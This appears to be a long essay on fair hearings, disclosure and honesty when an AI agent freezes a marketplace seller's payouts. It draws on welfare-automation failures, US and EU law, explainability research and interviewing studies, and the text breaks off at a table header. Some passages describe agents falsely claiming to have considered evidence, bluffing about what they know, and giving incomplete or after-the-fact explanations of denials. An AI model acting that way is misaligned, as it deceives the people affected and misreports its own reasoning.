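If *H* is $500 and *G* is $2,000, hearings are worth holding if they cost up to about $168 per dispute. If hearings cost nothing, they are worth holding unless releasing a counterfeiter is at least about 20 times as bad as freezing an honest seller.

The inequality counts everyone's losses equally, but a marketplace may not. The marketplace pays *c*, while the honest seller bears most of *H*, so a marketplace that counts only its own costs will hold too few hearings, even when they are cheap. Low costs also make hearings easy to fake, because a program can send ten thousand people a polite assurance that it has considered their comments for less than it would cost to consider them.

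### Two governments that asked and did not listen

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. Claimants later sued, and a federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), at a stage when it had to take their allegations as true. When the reports didn't match, MiDAS sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, often to an online account the person no longer had any reason to open. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system automatically found fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

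The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 93 per cent of them. In a larger review, reported in 2017, it found that 85 per cent of 40,195 computer-only findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. Many innocent people were therefore accused even when staff were involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference between the rates does not measure how much staff improved the decisions.

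Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Those benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. A man might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and properly claim benefits for the other half. The scheme would average his A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which he earned nothing, and calculate a debt he didn't owe.

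The government asked people to check the figures, but they had to correct them with payslips that might be several years old, and if they didn't, the average could stand as proof of debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that early letters left out the number of the helpline set up to handle questions about them. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid back roughly A$751 million. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission on the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report.

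Both schemes support the first three premises. The people accused suffered severe losses, the software was often wrong, and the accused knew the missing fact, such as the month in which a job had ended. Both schemes also offered a nominal chance to respond, but it was worthless because the governments let an unanswered message settle the case, even if the person had never seen it. An agent would repeat this mistake if it treated its finding as proved whenever the seller didn't log in within ten days.

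Robodebt also shows that a hearing can correct one person's case and leave the same error in others. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The people who won escaped their debts, but the government did not appeal against the rulings and went on averaging other people's income until November 2019. An operator that reverses a freeze because its software misreads invoices should also check the other invoices.

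### Private power, loyalty and lies

Operators can object that only governments owe people due process. In the United States this is largely correct under constitutional law, so the seller could not use *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about welfare payments, against a private marketplace. English judges have also applied the principle to private bodies, including clubs, trade associations, mutual societies and, in *John v. Rees*, the Labour Party. But those bodies had rules that bound their members, and Megarry asked whether the wording was clear enough to exclude a hearing. A marketplace's terms may say plainly that it can suspend anyone at any time.

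The objection therefore has some force against a lawsuit but much less against the argument itself, since none of the four premises mentions the state. Losing a month's income harms the seller just as much whoever takes it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that people judge private platforms by public standards because the platforms make and enforce rules much as governments do. People ask whether a platform's power to decide is rightful and whether they can challenge its decisions, not just whether those decisions are accurate.

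Abiri also warns operators against expecting too much from good procedure. An appeals board can make a platform's moderation less arbitrary, but it cannot justify the platform having so much power over what people say. Likewise, a hearing can address the seller's claim that her headphones are genuine, but not a challenge to the agent's authority.

The agent can hear the seller and still be loyal to the marketplace it works for, because considering her evidence is different from arguing her case, which a good employee would not do. The marketplace presumably wants to remove counterfeits and keep honest shops, and it needs her evidence for both. Loyalty and a fair hearing do conflict if the operator profits from mistakes or instructs the agent to answer every dispute with a standard refusal. The agent may then be unable to give her a hearing, but it can still refuse to tell her that it has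 examined her evidence when it hasn't.

The agent's loyalty to its client does create a problem that a trial avoids. In a trial, a lawyer can be partial because a judge listens to both sides. The marketplace's agent investigates, accuses and decides, all for the same client. This is a good reason to doubt that the agent's own hearing is enough, but it doesn't justify skipping the hearing.

The last worry is that a hearing invites lies, but that risk depends on whether the agent checks the answers. If it accepts any invoice that looks right, then at the earlier forgery rate of 60 per cent it will release about 32 counterfeiters instead of 3, along with the same 55 honest sellers. Hearings would then be worth holding only if releasing a counterfeiter were less than about 1.7 times as bad as freezing an honest seller. Checking invoices with the supplier raises that limit to about 20. The risk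 of lies is therefore a much better reason to check what people say than to deny them a hearing.

Dishonest sellers can also use software to send thousands of disputes. A workable limit is one hearing for each adverse action, with another only when the person offers something new that the agent can check. The wording of the questions also matters, because a dishonest person who writes well can seem more convincing than an honest person who knows little English. Bellovin quotes the *Goldberg* court's requirement that the opportunity to be heard fit the capacities of those who need it. A specific question such as "Where did you buy these, and when?" is easier to answer well than an empty box marked "Appeal".

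### Whether being heard makes a decision seem fairer

If hearings are partly a form of respect, people who get one should notice the difference. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* by giving 179 students a task for which an experimenter set the goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

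That finding supports the respect argument but also shows how an operator could abuse that argument. If talking to someone who can't change the decision makes people feel better treated, a marketplace could gain goodwill with a sympathetic chatbot that has no power to lift a freeze. Fairness ratings measure how a procedure seems to people, who may not know whether anyone used what they said.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether being able to appeal an automated decision makes it seem fairer. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people loan decisions and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system and whether the applicant could contest the result. The chance to contest raised ratings of how fair the procedure was. Explanations raised ratings of how fairly the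 applicant had been informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating.

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) gave social media users an unfavourable automated moderation decision and compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals improved users' ratings of fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control. In their written appeals, many users also attacked the use of automation or the purpose of moderating content.

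The difference may lie in what the participants expected. People judging a loan on paper could suppose that the lender would take an objection seriously. Facebook's users may have learned from years of experience to doubt that Facebook would, as the title suggests. Neither experiment tested that explanation or put people's own income at risk, so both are weak guides to how the seller would feel. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. Some of their reasons concerned dignity, but they also thought such a review gave them the best chance of winning.

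A hearing by the agent alone is likely to satisfy the accuracy argument better than the respect argument. If the agent checks the invoice and lifts the freeze, it has corrected the mistake whether or not the seller feels that anybody listened. If the agent keeps the freeze in place, she may well want a person to have made that decision.

### What developers tell their models

An operator decides what its agent may do, but the developer of the underlying model has already trained it to treat people in certain ways. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to follow the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of a principal (Anthropic, an operator or a user). Claude therefore should not falsely assure the seller that it has examined her invoice. Users get further protections that an operator cannot remove. For example, Claude should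 tell them what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. The seller may therefore be better protected in the help chat, where she counts as a user, than by email.

The constitution contains no procedure for a person outside that circle who says that Claude has misjudged her, so Claude would have to work one out from general instructions about honesty, care and judgement. The text is evidence of what Anthropic intends rather than how Claude behaves, since Anthropic concedes that Claude may not live up to the document's ideals and says it will report departures in its system cards.

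OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, which covers the seller. But the Spec's chain of command, which determines whose instructions count, runs from OpenAI through developers to users, so it gives her no position from which to object.

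Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found two relevant changes from the old text. The list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties, alongside harmful instructions and the model's own failures. The seller's case could involve either manipulation or model failure, since she may be a counterfeiter trying to fool the agent or the victim of its mistake. The new text is also less specific about the model's mistakes. The earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) listed inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of an error the model might make. Recording an honest woman as a "counterfeit seller" in her file would be that kind of error.

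The other change concerns side effects, such as freezing the seller's camera income along with the headphone proceeds. OpenAI moved its rule on controlling them from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports that when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made no practical difference. For the seller, it at least means that more depends on whoever instructs the agent.

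Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a guide for development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), its central rules require a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around its restrictions. These rules protect the seller from an agent that exceeds its powers, but not from one that freezes her account by mistake while acting within its powers. The humans in control are the marketplace's staff, so she benefits from their control only if she can reach one of them.

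### The legal right to contest a decision

European law is more specific than the developers are. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

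Those rights would cover a sole trader in Lyon if a program froze her monthly income and a court found the effect significant enough. Unlike the common-law principle, Article 22(3) does not clearly require the marketplace to hear her *before* the freeze, because a person can contest a decision only after someone has made it.

Operators might try to avoid the article by having a human give final approval. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A German credit agency had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends freezes to staff who almost always agree. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract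 of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest, because people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about her using certain systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. It doesn't give her a hearing, and software that looks for counterfeit headphones is probably not on the list. Under the original timetable, the article applied from 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* summarises amendments, agreed by negotiators in May, that change the high-risk rules and postpone the main ones for listed systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but relies on the same definition of high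 risk, so it is uncertain how much anyone can demand under it before then.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of Article 22. It lifted the general restriction on automated decisions, except for those that use especially sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules took effect in February 2026. A British seller therefore has less power than a French one to object to the use of automation, but about the same right to contest the decision.

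The EU may yet loosen its own rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a contract can justify automation even when a human could make the same decision, but it would keep the rights in Article 22(3). Member states' first compromise text seemed to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised text in May again described a right not to be subject to automated processing.

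Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

The closest match to the seller's case is the EU's 2019 regulation on relations between platforms and businesses. When a marketplace restricts or suspends a business seller, Article 4 requires it to give her an opportunity to clarify the facts through its complaints process. The Digital Services Act, a later law on online platforms, adds further complaint rights. The Commission's package would phase out the 2019 regulation, which the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) also covers. For now, a marketplace that freezes a French trader's payouts and ignores her explanation risks breaching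 Article 4.

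## What the affected person must be told

A chance to clarify the facts doesn't much help a seller who doesn't know which facts count against her. In its two-line notice, the agent accused her of selling counterfeits and announced the freeze, but it didn't mention the buyers' complaints or the invoice. If the agent has misread the wholesaler's name, she has no way to find out.

### Explanation and justification

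An explanation shows the seller how the agent reached its finding, and a justification shows her why a rule makes the result acceptable. A person can dispute either one, as in Diakopoulos's loan example. Here, the explanation consists of the complaints, the low prices and the wholesaler missing from the brand's list. The justification might be that the marketplace's rules let it hold a suspected counterfeiter's earnings so that there is money for refunds.

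She can challenge the explanation by showing that the wholesaler is Harlow, not Harbour. She can also accept every fact and challenge the justification, because a rule about headphone refunds is no reason to hold her income from cameras. If the notice lists the evidence but omits the rule, she won't know she can make the second argument.

Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly to mean the case for using a model at all, on everyone it is applied to. That case rests largely on the model's track record, which experts have to establish because ordinary people can't test a model themselves. The marketplace should therefore assure the seller that it has measured how often its agent is wrong, though this would not settle her own dispute.

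### What common explanations can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues asked whether the best-known tools for explaining a model's decisions would help someone overturn one. To do that, a tool has to show that the decision about that person was normatively incorrect (false) or epistemically incorrect (not what their true features warrant).

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the affected person's data that would have reversed the decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered versions of the person's case and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for them. Each weight shows which way a feature pushed the output. Anchors looks for a short list of conditions under which similar cases nearly always get the same decision.

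Any of these can reveal something that defies common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data. It rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382, even though asking for more money should hardly make anyone a safer borrower.

Suppose a seller learns that the agent would not have acted against her if her prices had been 29 per cent below other shops' instead of 30. If two sellers this similar deserve the same treatment, the agent is wrong about one of them, but not necessarily about her. The mistake may be in not acting against a seller at 29 per cent.

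A strange LIME weight is even weaker evidence that the decision was wrong. In one counterexample, a person's true probability is 60 per cent and the model's estimate is 80 per cent. The estimate falls as a feature increases, when it should rise. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the model still decides correctly about this person and everyone nearby. Anchors can reveal a wrong decision nearby, but again it may concern somebody else. Most models make errors somewhere near almost anyone, so Freiesleben and colleagues consider such errors too weak a reason to reverse a decision.

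Huang and Grote set a lower standard because they think the evidence only needs to justify a review. They also argue that Kenji, their rejected job applicant, may rely on the counterfactual about his race even if an extra year of experience would be a smaller change. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

Kenji still has to receive that counterfactual, and the employer has little reason to choose it. Checking every possibility also takes a lot of work, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features. Combinations matter because a model might reject an applicant who would still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but would be accepted if she were a white man.

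Huang and Grote would let people put their own "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker's help. They would limit the number of questions, because unlimited answers could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private data. For clerical mistakes, they recommend a much simpler approach: showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

### Three grounds for reversal

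That check addresses one of the three grounds on which Freiesleben and colleagues think a decision-maker should, by its own standards, reverse a decision. If the seller can prove that a recorded fact is wrong, and the model would have cleared her with the correct one, the operator can't refuse to reverse the decision without doubting its own model. She needs to see the facts the agent used, including the wholesaler's name as the agent read it, and to know whether correcting the name would change the result.

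She can also dispute the conclusion with overruling evidence, which might include the brand's check of her serial numbers. To do this, she must know what evidence the agent considered to see what it missed, and she must be able to submit more. She must also explain why the new fact matters, because a model trained on fixed features cannot assign a probability to it. An agent built on a language model can read the brand's letter, though it may misjudge how much the letter proves.

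Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that a perfect model makes no more mistakes on average when it has more features. If every mistake counts equally, this is true at a threshold of 50 per cent but can be false at others. Suppose that 91 per cent of sellers like her sell fakes, and that new evidence splits them evenly into groups at 93 and 89 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the marketplace would stop freezing the second group and make more mistakes, because that group contains far more counterfeiters than honest sellers. But a 90 per cent threshold implies that freezing an honest seller is nine times as bad as missing a counterfeiter. When mistakes are weighted that way, the new evidence still reduces the total harm, so there is still a case for hearing it.

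The remaining ground is predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement about one person among equally good models. Suppose the marketplace trains 100 models that differ only in choices such as the random numbers used in training, and 70 would freeze the seller's payouts while 30 would not. Only one decision can be correct given her features, so either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, and a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. This assumes that her recorded features are accurate and that the marketplace has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The marketplace must also sample the models without looking at her case, because otherwise it could choose ones that agree.

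Asking several language models to judge the same file would be a rougher version of this test. The theorem requires models that come from one training process, which these don't, and they may share blind spots.

| Ground for reversal | What the seller must be told | How she could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact is wrong | Each fact the agent relied on, and whether a correction would change the finding | Compare the wholesaler's name with her invoice |
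| The agent ignored overruling evidence | What it considered, and how to send more | Point out that it never asked the brand about the serial numbers |
| Equally good models disagree | What share of them would have cleared her | Argue that the freeze depended on an arbitrary choice of model |

Operators can object that training extra models, answering queries and reading new evidence all cost money and may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that the right to contest is meaningless without this information, and that an operator who can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Their answer is strongest for the recorded facts, since telling someone what is in her own file costs little and reveals little. Their framework assumes that both sides want the right answer, and leaves open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests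 conflict.

### Why one true reason may not be enough

Even an accurate explanation can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the marketplace freezes payouts if the wholesaler is missing from the brand's list *or* if four buyers complain within ten days. The agent mentions only the wholesaler. The seller spends a week proving that Harlow is authorised, and her money stays frozen because of the complaints.

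*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often language models do this. The study turned seven sets of written rules into programs that could work out every reason for a denial. Four sets control access to software, and the others are simplified US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of denials from 420 invented cases, usually as short notes for an audit log. An explanation passed if changing some of the facts it cited, without changing the request itself, could reverse the denial.

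In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone made them ineligible. A model correctly told them about the assets but didn't mention the home. If they had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would still have been ineligible because of the home.

When several reasons applied, the five strongest commercial models passed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters passed in 44 to 97 per cent, and smaller open models in 23 to 70 per cent. With four or more independent reasons, even the commercial models averaged 84 per cent.

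The test was also lenient, since an explanation could pass without saying which change would work. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their concrete advice to the letter reversed the denial in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases. The cases were not a sample of real applications, so none of these figures estimates how often real applicants get bad advice.

Having another model check the explanations helped only when that model was asked the right question. Three models acting as judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations one of the top two marks for correctness. But given a useful explanation and a useless one, a judge would rank the useful one higher only 56 to 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50. When Arunkumar asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge reached 97 per cent, but the weakest reached only 67.

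Adding an instruction to name every rule behind the denial raised the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. When Arunkumar instead put the program's complete list of reasons in the prompt, the three small models tested this way had an average pass rate of 95 per cent.

The study concerns people who want to know what to change, but someone who disputes a finding has the same problem. She has to rebut every ground that would justify the freeze by itself, so the agent should list all its grounds and say which would be sufficient alone. It should draw the list from a log, made at the time, of the evidence and rules it applied. Arunkumar notes from earlier research that language models' explanations often omit things that influenced their answers. An explanation written afterwards may therefore not match the agent's actual reasons.

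### The case for withholding evidence

If the agent tells every suspected counterfeiter exactly what gave her away, it helps the next one avoid detection. A professional with twenty accounts can lose one, read the explanation and adjust the other nineteen. Arunkumar accepts that naming every reason for an access denial can help an attacker probe the system, although he thinks disclosure is better on balance in benefit cases. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people are better placed to exploit what they learn about a model.

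The risk of helping counterfeiters evade detection is a much better reason to hide the detection method than to hide the facts in the seller's file. A counterfeiter gains most from knowing the threshold, the weight of each signal and which patterns trigger a flag, while an honest seller mainly needs to know what the agent believes about her. Telling her that low prices counted against her also reveals that the agent looks at prices, so letting people answer means revealing some of the method.

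Naming the buyers who complained could expose them to harassment. The agent can usually describe what they said was wrong with the headphones, and roughly when, without identifying them. That isn't enough if the seller's defence is that a competitor wrote all four complaints, because then she needs the names. The agent could check whether the four accounts share a payment card or address and tell her the result, and a human reviewer could examine the names.

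Disclosure can also help a liar invent a story that fits the evidence. Suppose that, in the invented marketplace, seeing the evidence helps about eight more of the 79 honest sellers who dispute their flags (10 per cent) clear themselves. At the earlier figures of $500 for each honest seller kept frozen and $2,000 for each counterfeiter released, that saves about $4,000. The gain disappears if disclosure helps two more counterfeiters escape. The value of disclosure therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can reveal its evidence without making lies easier to tell.

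### Asking for her account first

Police researchers have studied this problem for years under the name "strategic use of evidence". According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, liars tend to avoid or deny whatever might incriminate them. An interviewer who starts with open questions can therefore catch a guilty suspect contradicting evidence she doesn't know about. An innocent suspect has less to hide and usually describes what happened.

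In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* (May, Granhag and Tekin, 2017), 88 people carried out a mock crime and then denied it. The interviewer had evidence about the first two stages of the crime but not the last. Some suspects heard all the evidence at the start. The others gave their account first, and the interviewer then either confronted them with any contradictions or pointed out the contradictions without judgement and let them comment. Both delayed methods exposed more contradictions than early disclosure, but only the non-judgemental one drew out more new information about the last stage.

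*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2021) also found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually. Oleszkiewicz and Watson urge considerable caution about the size of some effects, because small studies may have inflated them.

These results support asking the seller "Where did you buy the headphones, and when?" before showing her the invoice problem, but not deciding her case without ever showing her the problem. All of May and colleagues' suspects were guilty, so the experiment can't show how often the method harms innocent people. The evidence may also be wrong, and the seller may be the only person who can point out the error.

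An agent also has to act on what the seller says. Van Beek, Bull and Chen (2021), in *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, gave 50 police interviewers a witness statement that they didn't know was false. Each suspect denied the conversation that the witness described and offered an alibi that the police could check. Only 11 interviewers visibly took this up. Thirty-five neither accepted nor challenged it, and four dismissed it. Some of the 35 later wrote that they had kept an open mind, but their suspects could not have known that. An agent should tell the seller which of her claims it will check, and then report what it finds.

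Madfors, Oleszkiewicz and Jones, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, use gradual disclosure to test the evidence as well as the suspect. The interviewer describes the evidence vaguely at first, then more specifically, and invites an innocent explanation at each step. The agent might first mention a question about her supplier, then name Harbour, then show her the invoice line it read. If she says at the second step that she has never heard of Harbour, the agent has probably found its own mistake.

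Holding back evidence works less well in writing than in an interview, because the seller can take a day to reply and a counterfeiter can ask on a forum what the agent usually knows. But the agent also has less need to catch contradictions, because it can ask the supplier. Telling a counterfeiter about the problem with her invoice helps her little if the supplier won't confirm the sale. Disclosure does more damage to evidence that works only while the seller is unaware of it, such as a test purchase, so the agent has a reason to withhold that evidence until she has given her account.

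The method poses another risk to honest people. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* warns that someone who misremembers and later corrects herself can look like a liar. The agent should let the seller consult her records before she answers, and it should ask about a discrepancy before counting it against her.

With those limits, a sensible default is for the agent to ask her an open question in its first message, check her answer, then show her the remaining evidence and invite a reply before it or anyone else makes a final decision. It should do this quickly, because her money is already frozen and each day of waiting does her some harm. If the only evidence is a document she supplied, the agent may as well show it to her at once.

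### Honesty towards the seller

Asking the seller for her account before showing her the evidence is fair only if she understands the situation. In a help chat, a courteous agent can seem to be on her side. Before asking where she bought the headphones, the agent should tell her that it is an AI, that it acts for the marketplace, and that the marketplace may use her answers against her. Otherwise she may assume that a person has already read her invoice, or confide in the agent as if it worked for her.

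The agent should also tell her how sure it is. In the invented figures, only 48 per cent of flags are right, so it would be false to say "We have determined that you sell counterfeits." The agent could truthfully say "I suspect that your headphones are counterfeit, but about half the sellers I flag turn out to be honest." If it has no measured error rate, it should describe what it has and hasn't checked rather than make up a percentage.

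The agent can honestly withhold evidence for a time if it says that it is doing so and when it will disclose the rest. Bluffing is dishonest, so if the agent has asked the brand about her serial numbers, it may say so, but it must not say that the brand called them fake if the brand has not replied. Bluffs can also backfire. According to van Beek and colleagues, earlier research found that fabricated evidence makes guilty suspects less likely to confess and is linked to false confessions by innocent ones.

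An agent that words its questions to make the seller overestimate how much it knows is also deceiving the seller, even if every sentence is accurate. Anthropic's rule against deceiving third parties would forbid this. May and colleagues think their best method worked partly because suspects overestimated how much the interviewer knew, so an honest agent may learn less from counterfeiters than the interviewers in these experiments did.

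The agent should also be honest about how strong its evidence is. Police officers interviewed for *A Ronin Without a Master*, a paper on digital evidence in England and Wales, said that colleagues may rely too heavily on signals such as IP logs and that suspects may struggle to understand technical details. If the agent linked the seller to a banned shop because both used the same internet address, it should tell her that unrelated people can share one, for instance in a café, because she may not have thought of that explanation.

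## When a dispute should stop the action

The seller's $6,200 stays frozen while the agent waits for the supplier to confirm her invoice, which may take a week. The agent has to decide what to do with the money in the meantime, as well as whether the headphones are fake.

Officials in New York once treated whether to keep acting against someone and whether their conclusion about him was right as separate questions. They had stopped Juan DeJesus's welfare payments because he refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, and he said he didn't use drugs. They restored the payments the day after he filed a lawsuit. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone had settled whether he used drugs.

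### A hearing before or after

DeJesus was one of 20 plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave recipients seven days' notice before stopping their benefits and let them send a written statement to a senior official. They could appear in person before an independent hearing officer only after the payments had stopped, and they received the missed payments if they won.

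The Court ruled that the payments must continue until the person has had a hearing. Back payments come too late for someone on welfare, because stopping the money may take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". It is also hard to fight a welfare office while looking for food and rent. The Court accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people and probably never recover the money, and suggested holding hearings promptly to keep that cost down. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were defrauding it.

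*Goldberg* does not require a hearing first in every case. The Court cited earlier decisions that had let officials act at once and hear objections later, for instance when they seized food unfit to eat.

Six years later, the Court decided that a later hearing was enough in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, and considered his written reply before it stopped the payments. The Court weighed three factors:

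1. the private interest that the action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk;
3. the government's interest, including what the extra safeguard would cost.

On each factor, the Court found less reason for a prior hearing than in *Goldberg*. Disability benefits don't depend on need, so a worker who lost them might have savings or qualify for welfare. Doctors' written reports decide most disability cases, whereas a welfare case often depends on whether a witness is telling the truth. The Court also expected prior hearings to add cost, because most people would use every hearing available if their benefits continued in the meantime.

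The Court's view of the first factor is the least convincing. The Court acknowledged that more than a year passed between the end of payments and a final decision after a hearing. Back pay would not have undone the harm that Justice Brennan described in his dissent. The Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

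The evidence on the second factor was also poor. The parties' estimates of the share of decisions reversed ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which cases they counted. The same difficulty arises with Medicare appeals.

The majority reasoned about disabled workers in general because it thought procedural rules should suit the usual case rather than the rare exception. An agent has less need to rely on averages because it can easily ask the seller when her rent is due and what else she lives on, and then judge the harm to her in particular.

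### Laws that fix the effect of a dispute

Weighing three factors for every dispute takes time, and the operator can favour itself when it weighs them. Legislators in several fields have instead set in advance what must happen when someone raises a dispute.

Under the U.S. Code's *Validation of debts*, a debt collector must send a consumer written notice of the debt within five days of first contacting her. If she disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the notice, the collector must stop collecting until it has obtained verification and mailed her a copy. She doesn't have to give a reason. If she disputes only part of the debt, collection stops only for that part. The collector may keep collecting during the 30 days until she disputes the debt. The law sets no deadline for the verification, presumably because the collector is the one who loses by waiting.

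Banks have a deadline for investigating disputes. The U.S. Code's *Error resolution* gives a customer 60 days after her statement to report a mistaken or unauthorised electronic transfer and say why she thinks it is wrong. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits her with the disputed amount and lets her spend it. A bank that doesn't credit her in time and doesn't investigate in good faith may owe her triple damages.

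Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, sets out the exceptions. The limit of ten business days becomes 20 if the transfer took place within 30 days of the first deposit into the account. The 45-day limit becomes 90 days for those transfers, for debit-card purchases at a till and for transfers that began abroad. A bank that reasonably believes a transfer was unauthorised may hold back up to $50 of the credit. It need not give any credit if it asked the customer to confirm a phone call in writing and she didn't do so within ten business days. But it can't refuse to start investigating until she has gone to the police. Examiners still find banks that pass the ten-day limit without crediting the account, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*.

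The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires a credit agency to reinvestigate an item that a consumer disputes, but lets the item stay in her file in the meantime. The agency has 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends relevant information during that time, and must delete anything it cannot verify. If it keeps the item, she can add a short statement, and later reports must note that she disputes it. The agency may drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, including one with too little information to investigate, but must tell her so, with its reasons, within five business days.

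A person who disputes a removal under copyright law takes more of a risk. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on liability relating to material online* covers websites that remove a user's material after a copyright complaint. The user can send a counter-notice, and the site must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant has gone to court. She has to give her name and address, accept a court's jurisdiction, and state under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake. Either side can be liable for damages if it knowingly misrepresents the facts. According to YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification*, the company also requires the uploader to explain clearly her right to use the content before it will forward a counter-notice.

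German administrative law gives the most protection to the person who objects. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung* (2026), the code of procedure for administrative courts, an objection to an official order normally suspends the order. Lodging the objection produces this "suspensive effect" (Wedekind, 2023). Brandenburg's *Objection* tells residents that they have one month to object and need not give grounds at that stage.

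The exceptions are broad. An objection does not suspend a demand for taxes or other public charges, an urgent police measure, or an order that another statute exempts. The authority can also order immediate enforcement if it explains in writing why the matter can't wait, and in a declared emergency it can skip the explanation. A court can restore the suspension and may require the person to provide security, such as a deposit.

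| Subject of the dispute | What the person must supply | What happens during the enquiry | What the other side must do to prevail |
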